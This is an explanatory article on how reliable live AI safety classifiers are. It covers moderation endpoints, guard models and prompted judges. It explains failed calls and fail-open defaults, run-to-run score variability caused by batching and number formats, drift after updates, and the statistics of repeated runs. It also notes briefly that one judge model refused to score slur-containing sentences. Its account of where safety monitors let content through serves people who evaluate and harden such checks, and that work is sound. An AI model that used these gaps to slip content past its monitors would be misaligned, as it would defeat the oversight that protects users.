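# How reliable are live safety classifier services? Failed calls, run-to-run variability and repeated runs

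## What a live safety classifier does and what can go wrong

A live safety classifier is a remote service that receives text or images and returns a risk score or a label of safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use these services to screen user messages and model replies. Social platforms use them to sort posts, and researchers use them to grade model outputs that are too numerous to read by hand. The provider runs the software and can update it, limit access to it or switch it off. Anyone who builds on the service therefore needs to know whether it returns a result at all, whether it returns the same result when given the same text twice, and whether it still returns that result months later. These checks do not show whether the result is correct.

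### From request to action

OpenAI's developer guide lists "how to shoplift" as a phrase that belongs in its "illicit" category, which covers advice on committing illicit acts. The phrase is a convenient example because the provider itself has stated the right label.

An application sends the phrase to OpenAI's moderation service in a request known as a call. A model on OpenAI's servers scores the phrase from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm. A higher score means more confidence that the phrase belongs in that category.

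To turn a score into a label, someone must choose a cut-off, the score at or above which a text counts as unsafe. OpenAI applies its own cut-offs and returns a true-or-false flag with the scores, but documents little about where the cut-offs lie. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, used the scores and flags on a very large set of sentences to infer a cut-off of 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.629 for the French company Mistral. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, set a cut-off of 0.5 for four commercial services, also tried 0.7, and found that the choice could make a service look more or less fair to the groups they compared. A text that scores 0.45 is labelled unsafe with a cut-off of 0.40 but safe with one of 0.5. Developers can also combine rules, as in Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail Usage*, where the wrapper rejects a text if OpenAI flags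 it or if its highest category score passes a threshold.

The application can then block the message, hold it for a human reviewer, log it or do nothing. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. The application also needs a rule for when no score arrives, since OpenAI's reply can contain an error in place of the scores. It can let the content through, which is called failing open, or block it, which is called failing closed. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for Guardrails, a software library that wraps safety checks around a language model, describes a default under which a check that could not run counts as "not triggered" and the conversation continues. OpenAI calls this mode "fail-safe", but it fails open. Developers can turn on a strict mode to get an error instead.

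### Three kinds of service

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a live service built only for safety classification. Providers return results in different forms. Perspective API, the older toxicity service from Google's Jigsaw unit, returns numerical scores without a label, while Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety assigns severity levels, as *ExpGuard* (2026) describes them. A study that compares providers has to convert these outputs to a common form before counting results.

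A guard model is a language model that its developer has fine-tuned to label content as safe or unsafe. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the caller gives Llama Guard 4 a list of forbidden categories and the conversation, and the model writes either "safe" or "unsafe", with the codes of any violated categories on a second line. Llama Guard 4 fits on a single graphics processor, so an organisation can run it privately. It becomes a live service when a provider hosts it. The model returns words, so a caller who wants a score has to derive one. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page describes the usual method, which is to take the probability that the model assigned to the first token (the first fragment of text) in its reply.

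When a classifier replies in words, a program has to read the reply, and that program can also fail open. The wrapper in Mozilla.ai's *llama guard* documentation treats a text as acceptable unless the reply contains "unsafe", so an empty or garbled reply counts as safe.

The third kind, the prompted judge, is a general-purpose language model given written instructions to grade content for safety. If it complies, it returns whatever the instructions specify. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, asked for a label, a description of the context and a short reason in a fixed machine-readable format. Fasching and Lelkes asked their judges for a number and a yes-or-no verdict, and found that one of them, Mistral Large, frequently refused to score sentences containing slurs. Refusals and unreadable replies are a common enough concern that *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*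 (2026) lists "parse status" (whether a program could read the verdict) and fallback behaviour, along with accuracy, as components of a judge's reliability.

General-purpose models are also slower. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) benchmarked 33 systems. All but one of the general-purpose models took more than half a second per text, while almost none of the specialised ones did. On ordinary content moderation, the best systems of each kind detected about the same share of harmful material, 93 to 96 percent.

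### One case or an average

People use all three kinds of service in two ways. In a running product, the classifier acts as a filter, and one answer decides each case. In an evaluation, a researcher collects thousands of the classifier's answers and reports their average, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are unsafe.

Suppose that 20 texts in every 1,000 are so close to the cut-off that each call is equally likely to flag or pass them. In a chat product, chance then decides whether 20 users' messages are blocked or delivered, and a user who resends a blocked message once gets it through in three cases out of four overall. In an evaluation of 1,000 replies, 20 such texts add about ten to the unsafe count, give or take two or three. From one run (one pass over the whole set of texts under fixed settings) to the next, the published rate changes by roughly a fifth of a percentage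 point, which hardly anyone would notice.

A shift in one direction, by contrast, affects researchers more than most users. Suppose the provider updates the classifier and 30 more texts in every 1,000 cross the cut-off. Most users of the chat product see no difference, but a researcher who compares this year's chatbot with last year's finds three extra percentage points of harm that come from the classifier update. Averaging does not remove this error, because it cancels only errors that fall in both directions. Errors in one direction can be large in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,642 human labels and found that their mistakes inflated the reported success rates of attacks on language models.

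Missing verdicts also have different consequences in evaluation and live filtering. Waibl and colleagues excluded responses without a verdict from their averages and counted requests that a provider blocked outright as "harmful" verdicts. An evaluator can choose and state such rules, but a live filter cannot leave a case out because each message either reaches the user or does not.

### Four faults on one text

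The table below takes "how to shoplift" through a service with a cut-off of 0.5. The scores are invented.

| Fault | March, first call | March, second call | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | error | 0.62, unsafe | 0.62, unsafe |
| Different answer on repetition | 0.52, unsafe | 0.47, safe | 0.51, unsafe |
| Different answer months later | 0.62, unsafe | 0.62, unsafe | 0.31, safe |
| Stable wrong answer | 0.12, safe | 0.12, safe | 0.12, safe |

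A failed call returns no usable score or label because of an error, timeout, rate limit, refusal or unreadable reply. In the table, a retry (another call for the same text) recovered the score. An application that fails open, treating failed calls as safe, and keeps only the final label would record this history as "safe, unsafe, unsafe". A service that gave the same text different labels would produce the same record, so anyone using such a log to study stability will count failed calls as inconsistency.

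Run-to-run variability is the difference between outputs for identical inputs and settings over a short period. It is caused partly by the servers' arithmetic. The score in the second row moved by only 0.05, but the label flipped because the cut-off lay between the two scores. A text scoring 0.95 could move just as far without changing its label, so anyone who looks only at labels would miss the change.

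Drift is a lasting change in the outputs for the same inputs, usually after the provider has changed the model or its settings. If one call in March returns 0.52 and one in September returns 0.47, the difference could be drift or run-to-run variability. Repeated calls in each month indicate drift if the scores are close within each month but differ between months.

With the stable wrong answer, the service responds every time and gives the same score, but it passes a text that belongs in a forbidden category by OpenAI's own definition. The result is consistent but lacks validity, which is the correctness of labels by an outside standard.

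### Steady systems that contradict one another

Fasching and Lelkes provide the clearest evidence that stability does not guarantee validity. They built sentences from templates, combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups of people, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, an incitement to act on it. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, and adding positive and neutral ones brought the total to more than 1.3 million. They ran the sentences through seven systems: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, four prompted judges, and Perspective API.

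The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 at Perspective API to 0.943 at Mistral's endpoint. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this may be a difference of units, since a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing at every company. But a difference of units can't explain the scores for positive sentences about white nationalists. Mistral's endpoint scored these above 0.99, far above both inferred cut-offs, while OpenAI's scored them at about 0.02, far below both. Mistral's endpoint therefore flags praise of white nationalists as hate speech, and OpenAI's does not. A platform's policy might favour either result, but under any single policy one of them is wrong.

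Random variation between calls cannot explain gaps of this size, because the figures are averages over many sentences, in which such variation would largely cancel out. The services would still contradict each other if each returned the same score on every call. Fasching and Lelkes do not show that the services are this steady. They describe their work as a snapshot, and what they call "inconsistency" is the spread of scores across different sentences, not across repeated calls. That spread was wide for OpenAI's endpoint and very narrow for Mistral's, but a system that separates mild hostility from incitement should have some spread. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, separately measures how consistent one judge is across repeated runs and how far different judges agree.

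Guard models also disagree with one another. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured agreement between three of them using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two raters always agree. Kappa was 0.604 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.340 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.301 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. Models can disagree even when they share a developer and a written policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Meta's general-purpose Llama 4 and Meta's guard model both applied the rules of the social network Bluesky, but the guard model labelled as safe many posts that Llama 4 had labelled as rude or as nudity.

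Chance and Chang come closer to showing steadiness and error in the same systems. They submitted 300 social media posts containing slurs, some hostile and some reclaimed by the communities that the slurs target, and queried each system three times. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat gave essentially identical reasons in all three runs. Yet across all the systems tested, agreement with annotators from those communities lay between −0.10 and 0.30 in kappa, so at best modest and at worst below chance. The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, which is about as consistent as a classifier can be. (The study also reports written reasons from OpenAI's moderation endpoint, an output that OpenAI's guide does not describe, so its figures for that system need caution.)

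In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) define two quantities. The first is the probability that a judge keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, and the second is the probability that it changes its verdict when an edit changes the correct answer. They prove that neither quantity limits the other. For example, a judge that always returns the same verdict scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Among seven judges deciding whether scientific claims overreached their evidence, compared at settings where the first quantity was at least 0.90, the values were 0.945 for the first and 0.319 for the second. The proof also applies to safety grading, but these values do not because they come from a different task.

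### Which evidence detects which fault

A table of final labels omits failed calls, so a tester needs a log of every call, including retries, to find them. The provider's outage records offer a rough outside check. To find run-to-run variability, the tester has to send identical texts several times within a short period and keep both the scores and the labels.

Detecting drift requires old outputs to compare with new ones, and repeated runs at both dates to distinguish drift from ordinary run-to-run variability. Knowing which model answered also helps. OpenAI offers both the alias omni-moderation-latest and a pinned version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, whose dated name is meant to keep referring to the same model. It also warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint, and that policies built on the model's scores may need recalibration.

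Testing a classifier's validity requires texts whose correct labels come from an independent source, usually human annotators working to a stated policy. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports such results for each category as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means that every harmful text scores higher than every harmless one. The values range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with 0.747 for "illicit", the shoplifting category. OpenAI took these measurements when it released the model in September 2024, using the data then available. Repeating the test would show how much the figures vary between runs, but it would not correct the classifier's errors. If two services applying the same policy disagree about a text, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which, and services that agree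 may share the same error.

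## Why the same text can get a different score

Some of the variation in language models' output is deliberate, and callers can usually turn it off. The rest comes from arithmetic on the provider's servers, which callers do not control, so a score can change even when they have chosen every setting for repeatability.

### Temperature and the random draw

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides these scores by a setting called temperature, converts the results into probabilities with a formula called softmax, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature therefore controls how random the draw is.

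Suppose a prompted judge has to write "safe" or "unsafe", and the raw score for "unsafe" is higher by 1. The judge writes "unsafe" 73 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 97 percent of the time at temperature 0.3. At temperature 0, the software takes the token with the highest score instead of sampling at random, so the verdict should always be "unsafe".

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of temperature by asking models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 79 percent of the questions at temperature 0.3, but on only 50 percent at temperature 1. For the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the share fell only from 98 to 94 percent. The small model's overall accuracy hardly varied between repeats, with a standard deviation below half a percentage point,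 so the average alone would not have revealed the inconsistency.

Temperature matters only when the software samples a token at random. If a caller takes a guard model's score from the probability of its first token, that probability is computed before any sampling. A moderation endpoint that returns only scores has no token to sample. Developers who want repeatable verdicts from a prompted judge set the temperature to zero, which removes the random sampling, but the output can still vary.

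### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

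The order of addition can also change the total on real hardware. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format widely used to run language models. The next number above 1 in BF16 is about 1.008. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In FP32, which uses 32 bits, both orders give the same total.

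A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for every token. Rounding can make two identical calls differ only if the order of addition changes between them, because a server that adds in the same order each time also rounds the same way.

### How other users' requests change a score

A graphics processor (GPU) works most efficiently on many requests together, so the server groups incoming requests into batches. Batch size depends on how busy the service is.

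Batch size affects how the processor adds numbers. When a batch has many requests, each of the processor's cores can take one request and compute a whole sum alone. When it has only a few, most cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores. A sum of 100 numbers might become five sums of 20, which the processor computes at the same time and then adds together. This changes where rounding happens, which slightly changes the raw scores. A user who sends the same text at a quiet hour and again at a busy one can therefore get different scores, even with the temperature at zero.

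The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this account in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must therefore have diverged later.

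The company then replaced the kernels, the low-level routines that do the sums, with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence that batch effects caused the variation in that setup, although the test covered only one prompt and one model, on a server the company controlled.

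The fix slows the model down. In a separate test on a single GPU, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens with standard software. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after the company improved one of the kernels. The company did not put much effort into optimisation, so these figures may overstate the lasting slowdown. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the serving software SGLang now has a deterministic mode that builds on this work. Users of a commercial service still depend on the provider to turn such a mode on.

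Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, separated the effects of repetition and batching more directly. They ran each text alone twice, then in a batch with others. The second solo run never changed the top-scoring token. In a small Qwen model, running texts in batches of 32 instead of alone changed it at 62 of 32,640 steps, and at all 62 the top two raw scores had been within 0.05 of each other. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, compared batched output with a deterministic reference for five models of up to 14 billion parameters and found changes at 0.3 to 1.3 percent of steps, again mostly where two tokens were nearly tied.

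Batching does not always cause variation. With texts of 512 tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no change in the gap between the two leading scores at any of three batch sizes. With texts of 384 tokens, the gap changed at about 54 percent of steps in batches of 8 and 16, and at none in batches of 32. They attribute the combinations of text length and batch size that showed no change to one software library on one type of GPU. A stability test that uses texts of a single length could therefore show no variation even if the service's scores vary at other lengths.

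Researchers also disagree about whether larger batches increase variation. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that variation grew with batch size. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in smaller batches, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size had almost no effect on the typical amount of variation. The three teams used different models and measures. A user who knew how busy a service was still couldn't reliably predict the variation.

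### The older explanation

Thinking Machines Lab disputes what was the usual explanation before its experiment, concurrency. A GPU has many cores working at once. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, and that can differ every time. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation in a passage that Thinking Machines Lab quotes as an example of the view.

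The company's first objection is a test in which it multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times. Every result matched to the last bit, although the GPU was using many cores and rounding its sums. The company's second objection is that the kernels usually do not add to a shared total in order of arrival when a model processes a text. They have enough separate sums to give each core its own, or they combine partial sums in a fixed order. The server therefore returns exactly the same results for exactly the same set of requests. A single user sees variation because the other users' requests are different each time.

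The solitary reruns by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty support the same conclusion, since concurrency should have affected those too. The older account still holds in some cases, because some libraries use operations whose result depends on execution order, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) attributes to their speed. An outside user does not know which libraries a provider runs, so concurrency remains a possible cause in any particular service. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls the concurrency explanation incomplete, which seems fair.

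### Machines, number formats and expert routing

A large provider runs copies of a model, or replicas, on many machines. Each replica may use a different type or number of GPUs, and either difference can change the order in which numbers are added. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size at temperature 0. Token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and slightly more on Nvidia's A100 than on its L40S.

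The number format matters more. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changed tokens in 32,640 steps with BF16, 45 with FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer rounding) and none with FP32. Yuan and colleagues found that a model that reasons in writing produced diverging texts on more than 90 percent of a set of maths problems in BF16 and on 2.2 percent in FP32. They estimate that FP32 doubles memory use and running time, which gives providers a reason to avoid it.

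Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of variation. They contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. If two experts are nearly tied for a token, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is used. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists this routing among the causes of variation and notes that it can also depend on server load.

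Nearly all of these findings come from experiments on machines the researchers controlled. On live services, researchers have measured the variation but not its causes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the logarithms of the returned probabilities fluctuated around their averages. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that, across thousands of completions from OpenAI's service, the output still diverged at a small number of token positions despite fixed seeds, the starting numbers that make random draws repeatable.

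| Possible source | Laboratory evidence | Live services |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Measured; batch-invariant kernels removed the variation for Thinking Machines Lab | Inferred |
| GPU type and number | Measured by Yuan and colleagues | Inferred |
| Number format | Measured by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty and by Yuan and colleagues | Inferred |
| Different replicas | Inferred from the GPU results | Inferred; Chauvin and colleagues think it likely that successive requests reach different GPUs |
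| Expert routing | Described, not isolated | Inferred |
| All sources together | Not applicable | Measured for GPT-4.1 and for OpenAI completions with fixed seeds |

### One-pass scores and written reasoning

The effect of rounding differences depends on what the classifier does with its raw scores. If the caller reads the probability of a guard model's first token, the model needs only one pass through the network. It has not yet generated any text that a rounding difference could change, so the difference can only shift the probability slightly.

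The same small shift in a model's raw scores changes a probability near 0.5 more than one near 0 or 1. With two possible labels, a small shift *d* in the gap between their raw scores changes a probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a typical shift of 0.084 for their small Qwen model in BF16, which would move a score of 0.50 by about 0.02 but a score of 0.98 by less than 0.002. About one step in a thousand had a shift of 0.375 or more. A shift of 0.375 would move a score of 0.50 to about 0.59, but would change a score of 0.98 by less than 0.01.

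Fu and colleagues observed this pattern when they repeated prompts 50 times on single GPUs with four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably. They suggest that one call may be enough to estimate how susceptible an output is to this variation, since the probabilities show how close the alternatives were.

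For a text that is plainly harmless or plainly harmful, the noise should therefore change only the later decimal places of the score. The cut-offs that Fasching and Lelkes inferred for OpenAI and Mistral both fall in the range where scores vary most, so the noise is near its largest for borderline texts, where it can change the label. Applying the findings on language models to these moderation endpoints is an inference, because Fu and colleagues did not test such endpoints, and a provider could reduce the noise by using FP32 or hide it by rounding the scores.

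A judge that writes its reasoning before its verdict can vary between runs at every token. Chu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B changed its token at 0.48 percent of steps on a set of maths problems. If every token carried that risk independently, a one-token verdict would change in about one comparison in 200, but a 300-token explanation would differ somewhere in about three comparisons out of four. This estimate is rough because the risk is concentrated at near-ties between tokens, and some texts have many more near-ties than others.

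Once a token has changed, the model continues from different words. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two answers to the same question at temperature 0. In the first answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, so the model wrote "know". In the second, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so it wrote "have". A judge grading "how to shoplift" could have a similar near-tie between "steal" and "understand" after the words "The user wants to". Each word makes a different verdict more likely, so a difference in the third or fourth decimal of a raw score can change the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe".

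Many changes in wording don't change the verdict. For example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both acceptable answers for Feynman's birthplace. In the BF16 tests by Yuan and colleagues, more than 90 percent of the answers diverged, yet the reasoning model's accuracy on the same maths problems had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point across the 12 setups. On a second set of only 30 problems, the standard deviation was 9 points, or about three answers. Neither figure gives the flip rate of a safety judge, which can only be measured by repeating safety judgements.

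### Five identical queries to ChatGPT

Mike Thelwall and Yunhan Yang noticed changing probabilities when they used a language model to judge research. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), they asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to grade 96,800 journal articles five times each on the scale used in the UK's national research assessment, from 1* to 4*. The task is unrelated to safety, but the method resembles how callers get a score from Llama Guard.

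The model wrote a short reply such as "Score: 3*". Thelwall and Yang also requested the five most probable tokens at each position. They took the probabilities of the possible grades at the digit's position, scaled them to add up to 1 and calculated a weighted average. In one case, the digit 3 had a probability of 99.7 percent and the digit 2 had nearly all the rest, which gave a score of 2.997.

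For another article they printed all five results. Each gave a grade of 3*, so the grades alone would not have shown that the underlying probabilities differed. Four of the replies read "Score: 3*". The probability of the 3 was 82 percent in two of them and 92 percent in the other two, with the remainder on 4*, so the weighted score was 3.18 twice and 3.08 twice. The fifth reply was formatted differently and had a probability of 90 percent.

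Temperature is unlikely to explain the different probabilities in the four matching replies, because the software draws a token after the model has computed the probabilities, and the text before the digit was the same each time. A model update is also unlikely, because Thelwall and Yang used a pinned version and collected all their data within eight days. The remaining explanation is the servers. The jump from 82 to 92 percent corresponds to a shift of about 0.9 in the gap between the raw scores, more than twice the shift that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw at one step in a thousand. This may mean that the queries reached replicas with different hardware or software, but a comparison between a small Qwen model and ChatGPT is not enough to establish that. Thelwall and Yang chose the example to show that such changes happen, but they report that the probabilities were often the same from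 one query to the next.

A prompted judge can also write its score as a number, which is a different quantity from a token probability. When Thelwall and Yang asked ChatGPT to write percentages for the four grades, five identical queries about one article gave weighted averages between 2.65 and 2.80. The written percentages also poorly predicted which grade the model would choose when asked for only one. In the most common set of percentages, 3* had a 40 percent chance, but the model chose 3* for those articles more than 90 percent of the time when asked for a single grade. Token probabilities are better for studying small numerical changes, where the provider supplies them. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, supplied them.

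### What outputs alone cannot reveal

Repeated calls can show how much a score moves but not why, because a busier server, a different GPU, a coarser number format and a different choice of expert can all produce the same small change. The monitoring method of Chauvin and colleagues can detect a lasting shift in a model's probabilities, but it cannot distinguish a change of infrastructure from an update to the model. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

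Identical scores are also ambiguous, because the classifier might be consistent or the provider might be caching results, which means storing the score for a text and returning it when the same text arrives again. With caching, a tester who sends one text 100 times and gets 100 identical scores may have measured the classifier only once. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial services partly for this reason.

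Repeated calls can also add less information than expected. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe the shifts as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than true noise, because each batch shape always produces the same rounding. Calls sent in quick succession may be processed under similar server load and follow the same path, so a hundred calls in one quiet minute could miss a difference that would show up in two calls made at different times of day.

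## What repeated runs can and cannot prove

To calculate what sending the same texts again can reveal, suppose a researcher runs 1,000 chatbot replies through a live safety classifier. The classifier flags 80 of them as unsafe on every call and never flags another 880. The remaining 40 are borderline, and each has a 50% chance of being flagged on any call. Assume for now that the calls are independent.

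### A steady average with unstable labels

An average run flags the 80 plus half of the 40 borderline texts, or 100 texts in all, which is 10 percent. The number of borderline texts flagged varies like the number of heads in 40 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2 texts. That is 0.32 percentage points, so about 19 runs in 20 will give a rate between 9.4 and 10.6 percent.

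The individual labels are much less steady. A borderline text gets different labels in two runs half the time, so about 20 of the 1,000 texts change label on a rerun, a two-run disagreement of 2 percent. That figure understates the problem because most of the texts are harmless and never come close to being flagged. Of the 100 flags in a typical run, 20 are on borderline texts. Ten of those disappear on the rerun, and about ten new ones appear on other texts. Losing one flag in ten would matter to a platform that suspends accounts over single flags.

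The flip rate measures the same instability for each text separately. Yagubyan (2026) defines it in *The Coin Flip Judge?* as one minus the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. Over many runs, it is 50 percent for each borderline text in the example and averages 2 percent across the whole set. It equals the two-run disagreement rate here only because every text either always gets the same verdict or is equally likely to get either one. A text flagged in 10 percent of runs has a flip rate of 10 percent, but two runs disagree about it 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

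The flip rate also depends on the number of runs. The tester identifies the most common label after seeing the results, which makes a short series look too stable. A text that is equally likely to get either label has an average flip rate of 25 percent after two runs, 31 percent after five and 44 percent after fifty. Two-run disagreement doesn't have this bias, so it is easier to compare across studies with different numbers of runs.

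### More runs or more texts

The 0.32 points measure how much the rate would change if the researcher scored the same 1,000 replies again. Usually the researcher wants to know how often the chatbot is unsafe in general, and the 1,000 replies are only a sample of what it could write. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger unseen population and expresses the variance of a score as the sum of two parts.

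The between-text part comes from real differences in how often the classifier flags each text. In the example it is the variance of 80 ones, 880 zeros and 40 halves, which is 0.08. The within-text part comes from repetition. A text with flag probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) from call to call, which is 0.25 for a borderline text and zero for the others, so the average over 1,000 texts is 0.01. With *n* texts and *K* runs, the standard error of the flagged rate (its typical distance from the rate in the whole population) is

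√(0.08/*n* + 0.01/(*nK*)).

Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra texts shrink both.

| Design | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 texts, one run | 1,000 | 0.95 points |
| 1,000 texts, five runs | 5,000 | 0.91 points |
| 1,000 texts, unlimited runs | unlimited | 0.89 points |
| 5,000 texts, one run | 5,000 | 0.42 points |

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) explains why this holds generally. With a fixed number of calls, the second term, which reflects run-to-run variability, is the same however the researcher divides the calls between texts and repeats. It is therefore best to use as many texts as possible and repeat calls only when there are no new texts left.

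Repeated runs can reduce only the part of the variance that lies within texts. In the example that part is one ninth, so unlimited runs would remove 11 percent of the variance. Miller works through a case in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the questions. Two thirds of the variance then lies within questions, and collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the total variance. A safety classifier whose texts are mostly plain cases is much closer to the example than to Miller's case.

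Five runs on 1,000 texts produce 5,000 labels, but treating them as 5,000 independent observations understates the standard error, giving 0.42 points instead of 0.91. Miller warns against this pooling because several answers to one question are not independent draws. Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula early in their paper, although their later variance formula contradicts it. Researchers can avoid the mistake by averaging the five labels for each text first and then calculating the standard error from the 1,000 averages.

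Added texts also have to differ from the originals in more than wording. If a researcher expands 1,000 texts to 5,000 by paraphrasing each one four times, the classifier may treat all five versions alike, and the result may be little more precise than running the original texts five times. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller's correction for related questions roughly tripled the standard error. Sets of sentences built from templates carry the same risk.

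Setting a prompted judge's temperature to zero does not avoid the problem either. Suppose the borderline labels vary only because the software samples tokens at random. At temperature zero, each of the 40 borderline texts gets a fixed label, say 20 flagged and 20 passed. The runs now agree perfectly, but the between-text variance has risen from 0.08 to 0.09. The standard error is still 0.95 points, and repeats can no longer reduce it. The change can also bias the rate. If the judge had flagged each of the 40 texts 60 percent of the time, it would now flag all of them, and the rate would rise from 10.4 to 12 percent. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance. Where the provider supplies token probabilities and the judge answers without written reasoning, he recommends using the probability as the score, since it is already the average that many random draws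 would approach. This does not remove differences between servers.

### When repeats are worth buying

Repeated runs help more if the researcher cares only about these 1,000 texts. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the broader universe of similar questions, and notes that the two need different calculations. For the fixed set in the example, the calculation leaves out the between-text term, so the standard error is 0.32 points with one run and 0.14 with five. This calculation suits a company that wants to know how a classifier treats its own list of 1,000 known problem messages, or anyone who rescores old texts to look for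 drift.

Repeated runs are moderately useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot. Suppose both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts and the classifier grades the replies. Prompts that draw unsafe replies from one version tend to draw them from the other, so much of the between-text variance cancels when the researcher compares the replies prompt by prompt. If both versions have the variances in the earlier example and their flag probabilities correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.60 points with one run and 0.45 with five. Running five times as many prompts once each would lower it further, to 0.27.

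Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of language models on many benchmarks and found that, in these paired comparisons, results typically varied more from repetition than from the choice of questions. That would make repeated runs worthwhile, but the data come from tests with right and wrong answers, mostly with models that sample their answers at fairly high temperatures. On a code reasoning benchmark at a temperature of 0.2, the choice of questions caused more variation than repetition. A classifier that returns a score in one pass is probably closer to this low-temperature case.

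The best number of runs per text also depends on the price of a new text. From the formula above, it is √(c × within-text variance / between-text variance), where c is the cost of a new text, counted in calls. In the example, a second run becomes worthwhile when a new text costs more than 16 calls, and five runs are best at about 200. Replies collected automatically from a chatbot will rarely cost that much, but conversations that a specialist has to write and label may well.

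Money spent on repeats may also be better spent on another judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges grade 141 chatbot responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, using several wordings of the instructions and repeated calls. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the overall safety rate, and disagreements between judges over particular responses accounted for another 16.7 percent. Repetition accounted for less than half a percent. Using three judges and three wordings without repeats cut the projected standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost of a single pass. A design with five wordings and eight repeats cost 120 times as much and gained only an extra 5 percent.

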